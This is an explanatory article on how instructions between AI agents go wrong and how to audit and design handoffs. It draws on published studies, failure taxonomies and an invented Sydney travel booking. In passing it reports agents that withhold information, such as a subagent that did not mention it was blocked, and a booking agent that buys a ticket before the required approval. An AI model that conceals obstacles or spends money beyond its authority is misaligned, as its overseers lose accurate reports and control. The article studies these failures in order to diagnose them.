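# Checking Instructions Between AI Agents: Intent, Ambiguity and Complete Handoffs

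## What it means for one agent to follow another's instruction

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It plans a step, carries it out with a tool such as a search engine or a booking system, observes the result, and repeats until it has finished its task. Agents increasingly give part of their work to other agents. The sender is the agent that writes the instruction, the receiver is the agent that must act on it, and a handoff is the transfer of the task and any accompanying information. Even capable, cooperative agents can get a handoff wrong, because the instruction may omit something the receiver needs, be open to several readings, or lead to an action the sender did not intend. Checking instructions means catching these faults, preferably before the receiver has spent money or deleted a file.

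### The orchestrator, its subagents and the handoff message

Commonly, one agent, the orchestrator, divides a user's request into parts and writes an instruction for each. Subagents carry out the parts, often at the same time, and a merging step combines their results into an answer. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a working example built on the company's Claude language models. A lead agent plans its approach and saves the plan to a separate memory, because the system cuts off the model's context (the text it can take into account at one time) beyond 200,000 tokens, or word fragments. It then creates subagents with specific research tasks. Each subagent searches, evaluates the results and sends back its findings. The lead agent combines these and creates more subagents if the question needs further research. Finally, a citation agent matches the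 draft's claims to sources. Other designs fix the plan more firmly. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model draft a graph of tasks and their dependencies, which an ordinary scheduling program then executes.

According to Anthropic's documentation for its agent toolkit, a subagent normally starts with a fresh context that doesn't include the orchestrator's conversation, and the orchestrator passes it only one string of text. This string is the handoff message, and it has to include any file path, error message or earlier decision the subagent needs. The orchestrator gets back only the subagent's final message, without its intermediate steps.

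Developers deliberately keep the search results for one question away from an agent that is answering another, because models tend to perform worse as their context grows and long contexts cost more to process. But this separation also hides important information. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) describes an orchestrator that told a subagent to fetch growth figures from the World Bank's website. The site blocked automated visitors, the subagent did not mention this in its reply, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason.

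Keeping the agents' contexts separate is a design choice, and some systems relax it. Anthropic's toolkit also offers a "fork", a subagent that receives a copy of the whole conversation so far. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) presents a system for producing computer-checked proofs in which the orchestrator can attach background notes to a task, such as a list of statements already known to be false. Some customer-facing commercial systems pass the entire original context to the next agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) see little room for miscommunication in that arrangement in their report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. Miscommunication arises mainly when the sender has to decide what to write down.

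Anthropic's 2025 system ran three to five subagents in parallel. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the company had run a team of 1,000 agents, with one lead and 999 helpers, which produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Those agents also shared a database for claiming tasks and leaving notes, so they did not depend on handoff messages alone. Ordinary deployments are much smaller. Few of the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 were deliberately connecting agents to one another, except in coding tools that start worker agents for subtasks.

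### Three levels of intent

A sender's intent is the outcome it wants and the conditions it would insist on if asked, even if it never states them. A traveller who asks for a flight to Sydney rarely adds that it should leave from the city she lives in, but she would reject a ticket from anywhere else. When applied to a language model, "intent" is shorthand for a pattern of behaviour, namely which results the model would accept or reject given its task and context, and does not imply that the model has an inner life.

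What the user wanted, what the sender meant and what the message contains can all differ. The sender may misread the user, or understand the user correctly but leave part of that understanding out of the message. The receiver typically has only the message to go on, and may misread that too.

A receiver can therefore match the sender's intent perfectly and still fail the user. In one test, Stojanovska and colleagues gave an orchestrator lists of five books and asked for each book's release year. One was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. The orchestrator, OpenAI's GPT-5, had training data that ended before the novel appeared. It asked a subagent for the release year of the song "The Night We Met" by the band Lord Huron. The subagent answered 2015, the correct year for the song the orchestrator had asked about. The other four titles on the list, all books, were the best clue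 to the mistake, but the subagent never saw them.

Sometimes the receiver finds evidence of the error, but the error persists. *The Calamity Club* is another 2026 novel, but GPT-5 asked a subagent about a film of that name. The correct book appeared three times in the subagent's search results, yet the subagent guessed 1913, and GPT-5 adopted that as its final answer.

A sender can help a subagent find the right item by adding detail, and most of the author names that the models added for books they knew from training were correct. But once a guess is in the message, it looks the same as a fact. Asking the orchestrator to confirm the subagent's reading would not have caught the mistake about the song, because the orchestrator did mean the song. Only comparing the message with the user's own request would have caught it. *AgentRx* (2026), a work on diagnosing agent failures from records of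 their runs, treats misinterpreting the user's intent as a separate fault, and some of its diagnoses name the orchestrator as the failed agent for this reason.

### Ambiguous, incomplete and misunderstood instructions

An ambiguous instruction has two or more plausible readings that lead to different actions. In early versions of Anthropic's research system, the lead agent could delegate with a phrase as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", which fits both the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 and the supply chains of 2025. One subagent studied the first, while two others duplicated each other's work on the second.

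An incomplete instruction lacks a fact that the receiver needs. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example "set the counter". The message contains no value, so unless the context supplies one, any value the receiver uses is made up. If the program has two counters, the instruction is also ambiguous. Either way, the instruction is underspecified, meaning that even with the available context, it does not settle which action the sender intends.

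With a misunderstood instruction, the receiver takes the message in a sense the sender did not mean. Reid and colleagues imagine a power cut in which one agent manages the grid and another writes public announcements. The grid agent reports that "Substation 7 is now stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail, though it is still too fragile for a full load. The announcement agent takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and tells residents to resume normal use. They do, and the substation fails again. (The message is a status report rather than an order, but the receiver acts on it all the same.)

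Neither agent had any reason to notice that "stable" is arguably ambiguous, because each had only one meaning for the word. An engineer who also worked in public relations might well notice. Plainly worded instructions can also be misread. The same 2025 report cites Grok, xAI's chatbot, which appeared to take permission to make well-substantiated politically incorrect claims as a directive to be politically incorrect.

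A checker with enough context can find ambiguity and missing information in a message before anyone acts on it. A misunderstanding also depends on how a particular receiver interprets the message, so it becomes apparent when the receiver shows that interpretation in a paraphrase, a plan or an action.

### The running example: a trip to Sydney

Reid and colleagues' 2026 report describes an invented travel booking that combines several of these faults. A short-term contractor writes to the company's chat agent, which handles IT tickets, leave requests and many kinds of bookings. The contractor needs a flight to Sydney next week for a conference and two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chat agent can look up the conference dates and venue on the web. It passes the job to a booking agent, which makes the purchase.

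In a variation of the original case, the contractor also tells the chat agent to book nothing until the project's budget holder has approved the cost. A condition like this is a restriction because it rules out some actions.

The chat agent now sends a plain-text message asking for flights and a hotel near the venue, for two nights, for an employee going to the conference in Sydney next week. The booking agent assumes that any employee who travels is an executive and leaves from head office. It buys a business-class ticket departing from the wrong airport before anyone has approved the spending.

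| Detail | What the contractor wanted | What the message contained | What the booking agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination and stay | Sydney, two nights, near the venue | The same | Followed it |
| Traveller | A contractor | "Employee" | Assumed an executive |
| Departure airport | The contractor's own | Nothing | Assumed head office |
| Fare | One suited to a contractor | Nothing | Chose business class |
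| Budget approval | Before any booking | Nothing | Booked at once |

Reid and colleagues say the original message describes the request accurately but lacks important details. That is slightly generous, since the message calls a contractor an "employee", which makes the booking agent more likely to guess wrong. The chat agent had the approval rule and left it out, but it never had the departure airport, so somebody would have had to ask the contractor for it.

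The booking agent filled the gaps with silent defaults, which are values an agent supplies without saying so. These defaults were reasonable. In the original case, the assumptions about executives and head office are usually correct, and nothing in the message contradicts them. This makes them hard to catch, because a company that tested the system on its executives would find that it worked.

### Older answers, and why free text reopened the question

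People face the same difficulty whenever they talk, and in 1991 the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how they deal with it. Speakers rely on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that they share and know that they share. They extend it by a process called grounding, which *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises as presentation and acceptance. One person puts something forward, and the other signals understanding, for example by acknowledging it or asking a question. Speakers aim to understand each other well enough for their current purposes, and they try to keep the joint effort small. However, *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) points out that apparent acceptance can mask a misunderstanding, and that people readily take silence for agreement.

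Computer scientists in the 1990s tried to build some of this into the messages themselves. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came from research sponsored by the US defence agency DARPA and gave every message a formal type: "ask-one" marked a query, "tell" a statement of fact, and "achieve" a request that the receiver bring something about. Other slots named the language of the content and the ontology, an agreed vocabulary that fixed what the terms meant. FIPA-ACL, a later standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, defined 22 types, including "request", "agree", "refuse" and "not-understood". It specified their meanings logically, in terms of what the sender believes and intends. An agent that could not recognise a message or process its content was supposed to reply with "not-understood" and give the reason.

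Language models made it possible to drop this machinery. One model can send another a request to plan a trip without anyone first writing an ontology, and that flexibility is much of the appeal. But it also removes a check that used to catch bad messages. If a booking request omits a required departure airport, a conventional program stops with an error. A language model can carry on, because it can continue from almost any text. Reid and colleagues wrote in 2026 that when agents may pass free-form text, the range of possible failures is essentially unconstrained.

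Conversation could in principle make up for the lost structure, but language models are weak at establishing common ground. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reports a 2024 finding by Shaikh and colleagues that models make fewer attempts to establish common ground than people do and tend to presume it exists. Letting agents talk back and forth does not fix this. *PARLEY* (2026) tests pairs of models on puzzles where each partner sees different information. In one case, an agent named a "pink flip-flop" as the missing item, learned that this was wrong, and submitted it again, while its partner kept describing the remaining differences only vaguely.

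Some of the old structure is therefore worth restoring. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with well-defined inputs and outputs, and struggle when they have to deal with one another as peers. Structured handoff formats follow the same logic. Martin reports that the developers of the 1,000-agent team added something closer to "not-understood", a sentence in the prompt telling helpers to check with the lead if a task was unclear. Such an instruction only helps if the receiver notices that something is unclear, and in the Sydney case the booking agent filled every gap itself.

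## Finding where instructions between agents go wrong

A silent default produces no error message. The mistake shows up later as a wrong ticket or a wrong answer, when other agents may already have built on it. To find where it began, someone has to read the record of the run. Researchers have done this for thousands of runs, partly by using language models to read the records, and a team can use the same methods to audit its own system.

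### Auditing the handoffs

An audit starts with execution traces, the step-by-step logs of what each agent received, wrote and did. The messages alone are not enough. In the Sydney case, the message left out both the approval rule and the departure airport, and an auditor can only tell which of them the chat agent had by checking its context when it wrote the message. TraceElephant, a collection of failed runs used in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), includes the context each agent saw at every step. The auditor should also collect successful runs, because some faulty messages do no harm and the auditor can't count those from failed runs alone.

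The auditor then examines the messages between agents one at a time. Comparing a message with the user's request shows whether the sender misunderstood the user, as when GPT-5 mistook a novel for a song. Comparing it with the sender's context shows whether the sender dropped or changed any facts. The receiver's next action shows how it interpreted the message.

The label goes on the earliest fault, since later messages often only repeat it. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong pair ended up in the final answer. An auditor who marked every message containing "Quincy" would count one mistake several times. The paper therefore distinguishes agents that introduce an error from agents that pass one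 on or repair it.

Finally, the auditor traces the effect of the fault. The cleanest test is to correct the faulty message, leave everything before it unchanged and run the rest again. A model can act differently on the same input, so one successful rerun is weak evidence. It is better to run both the corrected and uncorrected versions several times. In the Sydney case, adding only the approval rule would still leave the booking agent guessing the airport and the fare.

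Two people should separately label a sample of the traces before anyone trusts the counts. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the share of cases on which they agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

### The MAST taxonomy

An auditor who wants a ready-made set of labels can start from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which groups 14 failure modes into three categories. It comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six experts read 150 traces from five open-source frameworks, without fixing any categories beforehand, until further traces showed no new kinds of failure. Three of the experts then labelled five traces at a time, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the definitions.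 After three rounds, their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88.

That agreement figure is based on 15 traces. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full dataset of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. In a test against the experts' labels, o1 found 77% of the failures they had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported matched theirs. This accuracy is decent for a survey, but it makes small differences between failure modes unreliable.

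The category shares differ between versions of the paper. In the third version, adding up the modes gives about 44% for system design, 32% for misalignment between agents and 24% for checking of the task's results. These are shares of all the failures found, not of the runs, and one run can contain several. The modes that bear most directly on instructions are these:

| Failure mode | What happens | Share of failures |
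|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | An agent breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% |
| Task derailment | The work drifts from its objective | 7.4% |
| Failing to ask for clarification | An agent meets unclear or incomplete information and carries on | 6.8% |
| Loss of conversation history | Recent context disappears and an agent reverts to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards what a colleague told it | 1.9% |
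| Withholding information | An agent has a fact that others need and does not share it | 0.85% |

The categories only partly reflect who misunderstood whom. The largest failure mode under misalignment between agents, at 13.2%, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its own next action, which need not involve a message. Without it, the category falls to about 19%. Also, disobeying the task specification counts as a design fault. In one example, a user asked ChatDev, a framework whose agents play the staff of a software company, for a version of the word game Wordle without a fixed word bank, but the agents used one anyway.

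The 0.85% share for withholding information covers only some of the failures in which information was missing. MAST gives other labels to cases where an agent lost its history or ignored a message. One missing fact can also involve more than one fault. Cemri and colleagues show a run in which a phone agent had the required username format but did not give it to its supervisor. The supervisor did not ask for it, and the logins kept failing, so the run involved both withholding and failing to ask.

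Different frameworks fail in different ways, so a team has good reason to audit its own. Agents on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, often stopped too early, while those in OpenManus tended to repeat steps. Diagnosing a specific failure can lead to a quick improvement. In ChatDev, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. Giving the chief executive the final say contributed to a 9.4% rise in task success with the same underlying model.

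These runs mostly used models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Today's models are far more capable, so the percentages for each type of failure have probably changed, but the definitions of those types should stay useful for longer.

### Four faults in the messages themselves

MAST describes what went wrong in a whole run, whereas *AgentAsk* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks at individual handoffs. Annotators labelled each message between agents in 824 execution logs, and their agreement was 0.84 on a version of kappa for more than two annotators. The paper sorts the faults into four types and explains each with worked examples.

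A data gap is a missing detail. For instance, a user asked for a program that turns any text into the shortest palindrome beginning with it, and included empty text as an example. One agent assumed in its message to the next that the text would never be empty. The resulting code looked up the first character without checking that there was one, so it would crash on empty input.

Referential drift occurs when a name or symbol stops referring to the same thing. In a puzzle about two rounds of an Easter egg hunt, Tank collected 20 fewer eggs in the second round than in the first. An agent dropped the round numbers "for brevity", and Tank's second-round count became 20 fewer than Emma's first-round count. That change gives 200 eggs for the other hunters instead of the correct 220.

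In signal corruption, a wrong value enters the chain and later agents treat it as true. In one example, a student reads a third of a 120-page book on Monday and a quarter of the remainder on Tuesday. An agent calculated Tuesday's reading as a quarter of the whole book and passed on "50 pages left" instead of 60.

A capability gap means the task has reached an agent with the wrong skills. For example, a question about a 100-metre tree growing 10% a year went to an agent in the role of an economist, which answered "2 years" instead of the expected 21 metres of growth.

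The last example shows that these labels depend heavily on judgement. The question was "How long has the tree grown", which suggests an answer in years, so an auditor could equally call it an ambiguous instruction. One of the signal corruption cases has the same problem. The user asks for the combined total of cups of water, cups of flour and teaspoons of salt. An agent converts the teaspoons to cups and gets 26⅙, but the corrected answer is 34, the sum of 26 cups and 8 teaspoons. A team that borrows these types would benefit from adding one for ambiguous instructions.

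Lin and colleagues report the shares separately for the audit and for later runs on five benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, where they tested a module that asks clarifying questions.

| Type of fault | Audit of 824 logs | Later benchmark runs |
|---|---|---|
| Data gap | 29.1% | 36.8% |
| Referential drift | 27.3% | 20.7% |
| Signal corruption | 36.8% | 30.9% |
| Capability gap | 6.8% | 11.6% |

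Signal corruption was the most common fault in the audit and data gaps were the most common in the benchmark runs, so neither column shows which fault is most common in general. In both, the two together make up about two thirds of the faults. The shares of the four types add up to 100%, so they don't show how many of a system's failures begin at a handoff. They also aren't comparable with MAST's 0.85%, because they count only faults at handoffs and because a data gap is any missing detail, whether or not the sender had it.

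### Asking a model to find the decisive error

Failure attribution is the task of using the log of a failed run to identify the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error. It is slow to do by hand, because someone has to read the traces. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts labeled 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. They spent about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes a run, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels. The resulting dataset, Who&When, is used to test whether a language model can do the same task.

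The definition is the rerun test in mathematical form. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run, replace agent i's action at step t with a correct one, keep the earlier steps unchanged and let the later steps adjust. If Z changes from 1 to 0, the pair (i, t) is a decisive error. If several pairs qualify, the earliest counts. In practice, the experts judged this by reading and did not rerun anything.

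Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using GPT-4o as the reader: showing it the whole log at once, having it go step by step and stop at the first mistake, or having it repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the error. Reading the whole log at once was best for naming the agent, with 53.5% correct. Going step by step was best for finding the step, but with only 14.2% correct. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 did not reliably do better.

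Results have improved since. *BLADE* first estimates which earlier steps each step depends on, then checks whether the receiving agent used them faithfully, and finally considers the whole log together with these findings. Without access to the correct answers, it found the exact step that went wrong in 54% of the Who&When runs from automatically generated systems and in 31% of those from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with longer logs. Much of the improvement came from using a newer model. When GPT-4o read the whole log at once without the correct answers, it found 13.5% and 3.5% of the steps on these two sets. Jev, the model that Guo and colleagues used, found 50% and 24% with the same method.

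Looser measures give higher scores. In *DeFA* (2026), the step-by-step method with three newer models found the exact step in 22% to 27% of the Who&When runs and came within three steps in about 60%. But about two thirds of those runs have at most ten steps, and a margin of three steps either way can cover most of a ten-step run.

The highest scores come from artificial failures, and they are weaker evidence about real failures than they seem. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, its makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. The faulty step is therefore known, and *BLADE* found it in 81% of the Magentic-One runs. However, inserting an error can leave traces of its own. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-counting classifier that looked at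 each step's reasoning separately, so it could not check one step against another. It picked the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs in the two text-based systems that record reasoning. GPT-4.1 picked it in 59% of runs when given the full logs of one of those systems.

On another benchmark with both kinds of failure, a similar classifier found 66% of the inserted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. The inserted and natural errors also differed in subject matter, which may explain part of the gap. Decisions that *BLADE* flagged for misusing their source were the decisive error 60% of the time in the Magentic-One runs with inserted errors, but only 12% of the time in the natural failures of Who&When. An auditor choosing a tool should look first at its results on natural failures.

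The human labels have limits too. Three annotators in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) agreed closely on the critical step in customer-service runs averaging 29 steps, with a kappa of 0.91, but kappa fell to 0.67 on programming runs averaging 120 steps. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that a run may contain poor steps other than the one marked decisive. The benchmark counts a tool as wrong if it picks one of those, even though that step may also be worth fixing.

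Automated attribution is more useful across many runs than for a single run. On the Magentic-One logs, all three of the original methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault, though they usually missed the exact step. A team can use such counts to decide which handoffs to read first, then have people confirm the diagnosis before changing anything.

### How small losses add up

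An audit also yields a rate. Suppose each handoff keeps the user's intent with probability 1 − e. After k handoffs in a row the chance that the intent is still intact is (1 − e)^k, so the share of tasks that have lost it is

1 − (1 − e)^k.

With an illustrative e of 3%, the intent has been damaged in about 14% of tasks after five handoffs (1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.14) and in about 26% after ten. An auditor can estimate e for a real system by taking the handoffs that began with the intent intact and calculating the fraction that damaged it. Small samples make this estimate imprecise. If 6 of 200 such handoffs are faulty, the estimate is 3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1% to 6.4%, and the loss after five handoffs could be from 5% to 28%.

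The formula is for a chain, in which each agent passes the task to the next. When an orchestrator briefs five subagents in parallel, the figure is also 14%, but it is the chance that at least one of them misunderstands the task, and the others may still be working well.

The calculation assumes that losses are independent, and they often won't be. If a sender always forgets the departure airport, the same tasks fail at every handoff while others never do. In the extreme case, 3% of tasks lose the intent at the first handoff and the rest never lose it, so the share lost after five handoffs is still 3%. The formula overstates the share lost when some tasks are riskier than others in this way. It understates the share if handoffs get worse along the chain and the auditor has measured only the early ones. With losses of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% at successive handoffs, 14% of tasks are lost, but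 an auditor who measured only the first handoff would predict 5%.

It also treats every loss as equally serious. Zhang and colleagues note that a run can contain several mistakes that do not all lead to failure. If only one loss in three changes the outcome, the relevant rate is 1% a step and the expected damage after five steps is about 5%. But an average like this can hide the cases that matter most. Forgetting an approval rule, so that the agent spends money without permission, is more serious than forgetting a preference for a quiet room. Estimating e separately for restrictions therefore makes sense, even if that leaves fewer examples to count.

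Lastly, the formula assumes that nobody ever repairs a loss. Suppose that a task which has lost the intent regains it at each later handoff with probability r. The share lost after k handoffs then becomes

e / (e + r) × (1 − (1 − e − r)^k).

With e at 3% and r at 20%, 9.5% of tasks are astray after five handoffs, compared with 14% without repair. As the chain grows, the share levels off at 13%, whereas without repair it would reach 46% after twenty handoffs. But an agent can only restore what it has some way of knowing. A booking agent that sees only "an employee going to the conference" cannot recover the word "contractor", so r is zero for that fault unless the agent asks or someone gives it access to the original request.

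## Deciding what a handoff must contain and checking that it is all there

Telling an agent to "include relevant context" leaves it to guess what the next agent will need. A designer can instead list the necessary facts in advance as required fields and delay the work until the message contains them. A message is complete when every required field has a correct, usable value.

### Working back from the receiver's decisions

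The list should come from the receiver's job, whatever the sender happens to have at hand. The designer writes down each choice the receiver will have to make and asks which facts would change it. A fact becomes a required field if a wrong guess would do harm and the receiver has no reliable way to look it up. For the agent that books the trip to Sydney, this gives something like the following:

| What the booking agent must decide | What it needs to know | Kind of field |
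|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | The traveller attends the conference | Objective |
| Which flights to search for | Departure airport, destination, conference dates | Inputs |
| Which hotels to consider | Address of the venue, number of nights | Inputs |
| Which fares are acceptable | Class of travel, highest cost | Limits |
| Whether it may pay | Whether the budget holder has approved | Authority |
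| What to send back | Itinerary, total price, refund terms | Output format |
| When to stop searching | For example, after finding three suitable options | Stopping condition |
| What to settle before buying | Facts that nobody has established yet | Open questions |

The objective is useful even when the other fields are filled in. If every hotel near the venue is fully booked, an agent that knows about the conference can look for one on a direct train line to the venue. The authority field covers what the receiver may do on someone else's behalf. For example, permission to search for a fare does not include permission to buy it. The open questions field lists the gaps the sender already knows about.

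The list can leave out facts with a harmless default, such as a preference for a quiet room, and details that only matter later. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that runs engineering simulations, in which the first agent compares each request with a checklist and asks the engineer about gaps. It collects only what the next agent needs to choose a modelling approach, such as the geometry, materials and loads. Finer details can wait, because they often emerge during the work and a long questionnaire at the start would overwhelm the engineer. Similarly, the booking agent can start comparing flights once it has the airport and the dates, and needs the approval only before it pays.

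Published advice on briefing subagents covers much of this list. According to Anthropic's 2025 account of its research system, each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. The company adopted this approach after short instructions, such as the one about the semiconductor shortage, led subagents to duplicate work. It also added rules about effort to the lead agent's prompt, such as using one subagent and 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact. Course slides from UT Austin turn the same four items into a form and include a completed example for a subagent that must find out why a schedule is out of date. In that example, the boundaries require the subagent to stop after finding one testable cause or after 12 minutes, whichever comes first.

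Anthropic's list omits authority and open questions. The omission is understandable for agents that search the web, where a mistake mostly wastes tokens, but an agent that can spend a company's money needs both.

### The whole history, a brief or a record

A sender can give the receiver these facts in three ways. It can pass on its whole history, meaning the conversation and everything it has done so far. The history contains everything the sender saw, but it is long, and the receiver has to pick out the important parts. The sender can instead write a brief in free text, which is short and can express anything but doesn't show what the sender forgot. Or it can fill in a record with named fields, each with a type such as a date or an amount of money. An empty field shows that a fact is missing, but the record has no place for facts its designer did not foresee.

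In June 2025, two AI companies published seemingly opposite advice on consecutive days. One was Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Its view, set out in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), rests on two principles: agents should share context, and actions carry implicit decisions. According to jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), the first principle means that a subagent should see everything the main agent saw, including the full history of its actions.

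Agents that work at the same time can make conflicting decisions even when they share a history, and the second principle addresses this problem. Suppose one agent books the contractor's flight while another books the hotel, and both have read the whole conversation. The flight agent picks a plane that lands late on Monday, and the hotel agent reserves a room from Tuesday. The conversation didn't specify the day of arrival, so the flight agent set it by choosing a ticket, after the hotel agent had received its copy of the history.

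Anthropic argued for separate contexts in an account published the next day. On the company's internal research test, a lead agent with subagents scored 90.2% higher than a single agent. Anthropic attributed such gains mainly to the extra tokens. Its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with 4 times for a single agent. Separate contexts also keep irrelevant material away from the lead agent. In an example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a subagent reads a customer's full order history and passes on only the 50 to 100 tokens that the main agent needs. This works best when a subtask produces a lot of text that is mostly irrelevant to the main task, and the sender can say exactly what to extract.

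The companies disagreed less than the titles suggest, because they were writing about different kinds of work. Anthropic also wrote that multi-agent systems were then a poor fit for tasks in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another. Cognition's business is coding, and Anthropic wrote that most coding has fewer tasks that can run in parallel than research does. In an April 2026 follow-up, Cognition restated its first principle as sharing as much context as possible, including to-do lists and plan files.

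Researchers have had a similar, more mathematical argument. Some proved that a single agent with all the information should do at least as well as a team that passes summaries, while others proved that the advantage of a team grows without limit as tasks get longer. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, trace much of the disagreement to what the proofs leave out. The proofs favouring a single agent assume that it works equally well however much text its context contains. The main proof favouring teams includes no penalty for handoffs.

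Anchan and Sen's own model includes both risks. The attention tax is the extra risk of error at each step because the context has grown long. The handoff tax is the risk of error from whatever a note to a fresh agent leaves out. They measure risk as −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of failure, so that the risks of successive steps can be added together. For small p, this is close to p.

Suppose that each step adds k tokens to the context, that each token adds λ to the cost of a step, that a note is s tokens long and that a handoff costs h. A chain of agents that each do one step then beats a single agent once the number of steps L satisfies

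L > 2(h + λs) / (λk).

In the paper's illustrative example, each step adds 400 tokens, each note has 300, λ (the harm per token of context) is 0.000005 and h (the handoff tax) is 0.02. With these values, the chain does better than the single agent from 22 steps onwards. If better notes halved the handoff tax, it would do better from 12 steps. If long contexts did no harm, λ would be zero and the single agent would always do at least as well as the chain.

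Anchan and Sen tested the model on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that had to keep the running balance of a ledger. Some entries reversed an earlier transaction or released money held by an earlier one, which they identified only by its ID number. In one system, a single agent kept its whole history. In the other, a fresh agent took over after every five transactions with a short note that listed the balance, every open hold and the last twelve transactions. With 20 transactions, the single agent got the final balance right in 49% of ledgers and the chain of agents in 64%. With 50 transactions, the figures were 4% and 18%, and with 100 they were 0% and 10%.

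The note suited this task unusually well. No reversal reached back more than twelve transactions, so a list of twelve was always long enough. The note's fields could be worked out from the decisions the receiver had to make, but most delegated work is harder to specify. The estimate of how much the notes lost is also imprecise. The estimated handoff tax was 0.036, or about a 3.5% chance of failure per handoff, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.18. The predicted break-even point was 10 transactions and the shortest ledger had 20, so Anchan and Sen did not test the range in which the whole history should do better than the note.

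A smaller test in the same paper gives a reason not to rely on the whole history even when it fits in the context window. The model solved arithmetic problems after reading up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text, with an instruction at the top to end with an answer line in a set format. It got the arithmetic wrong in 3.5% to 6% of cases at every length, but the share of responses without the answer line rose from zero to 25.5% as the text got longer, even though the instruction was still in the context.

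MarkovSim's agents work from records. The planning agent starts from a problem specification, a folder with a text description and any drawings or data files. The execution agent starts from a plan, in which each step states an objective, an approach with the necessary values, and a way to verify the result. The execution agent never gets the specification, so each step has to make sense without it. The system passed 16 of 18 runs on six benchmark problems, with a stronger model playing the engineer. Lei and colleagues did not test a version without the records, so the pass rate does not show how much the records helped. In two cases, a later step needed a detail that the plan had not provided for, and the agent had to repair the model it had built so far.

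A handoff can also be a short record, with the full history available to look up. *ESAA-Conversational* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes a tool that saves the full conversation with several coding agents in a log. The next agent reads a short handoff file and fetches parts of the log by topic or position when it needs them. The only evidence so far is one case study of the tool's own development.

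### What missing context costs the next agent

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured what happens when a coding agent takes over unfinished work without knowing what came before. They interrupted an agent at set points, such as after its first edit or first test result, while it worked on 75 real software issues. This gave 181 half-finished copies of the code. A second agent continued from each copy four times, once with only the code and once each with the addition of the full log, a free-text summary, or structured notes about the earlier work. The structured notes had fixed fields such as the changed files, the latest test result, the remaining uncertainty and the recommended next action.

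The table gives the median number of events (model actions and tool results) that each of three models needed, followed by the share of tasks it solved.

| What the second agent received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 99 events, 46.4% | 49 events, 42.5% | 175 events, 34.3% |
| Full log | 41 events, 52.5% | 21 events, 49.2% | 73 events, 49.2% |
| Free-text summary | 53 events, 51.4% | 33 events, 44.2% | 123 events, 43.6% |
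| Structured notes | 55 events, 50.8% | 39 events, 43.6% | 125 events, 44.8% |

Missing context mainly creates extra work. An agent with only the code has to work out what its predecessor changed and rerun the same tests. Adding any form of context cut the median number of tokens by 42% to 63%. This held even for the full log, although its median opening prompt was 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 for either kind of notes.

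The effect on the share of tasks solved is less clear. The full log helped all three models, but the gains from notes were statistically significant only for Devstral. In the 110 cases where the inherited work was unfinished, Gemma solved slightly fewer tasks with notes than with the code alone.

Structured notes did not reliably beat free text either. On one issue in the testing tool pytest, the second agent succeeded with the log or the summary but failed with the structured notes, which did not make clear whether the earlier tests had passed. On an issue in the documentation tool Sphinx, only the structured notes led to a solution. They listed the bug, the relevant test and a doubt about the first agent's partial fix.

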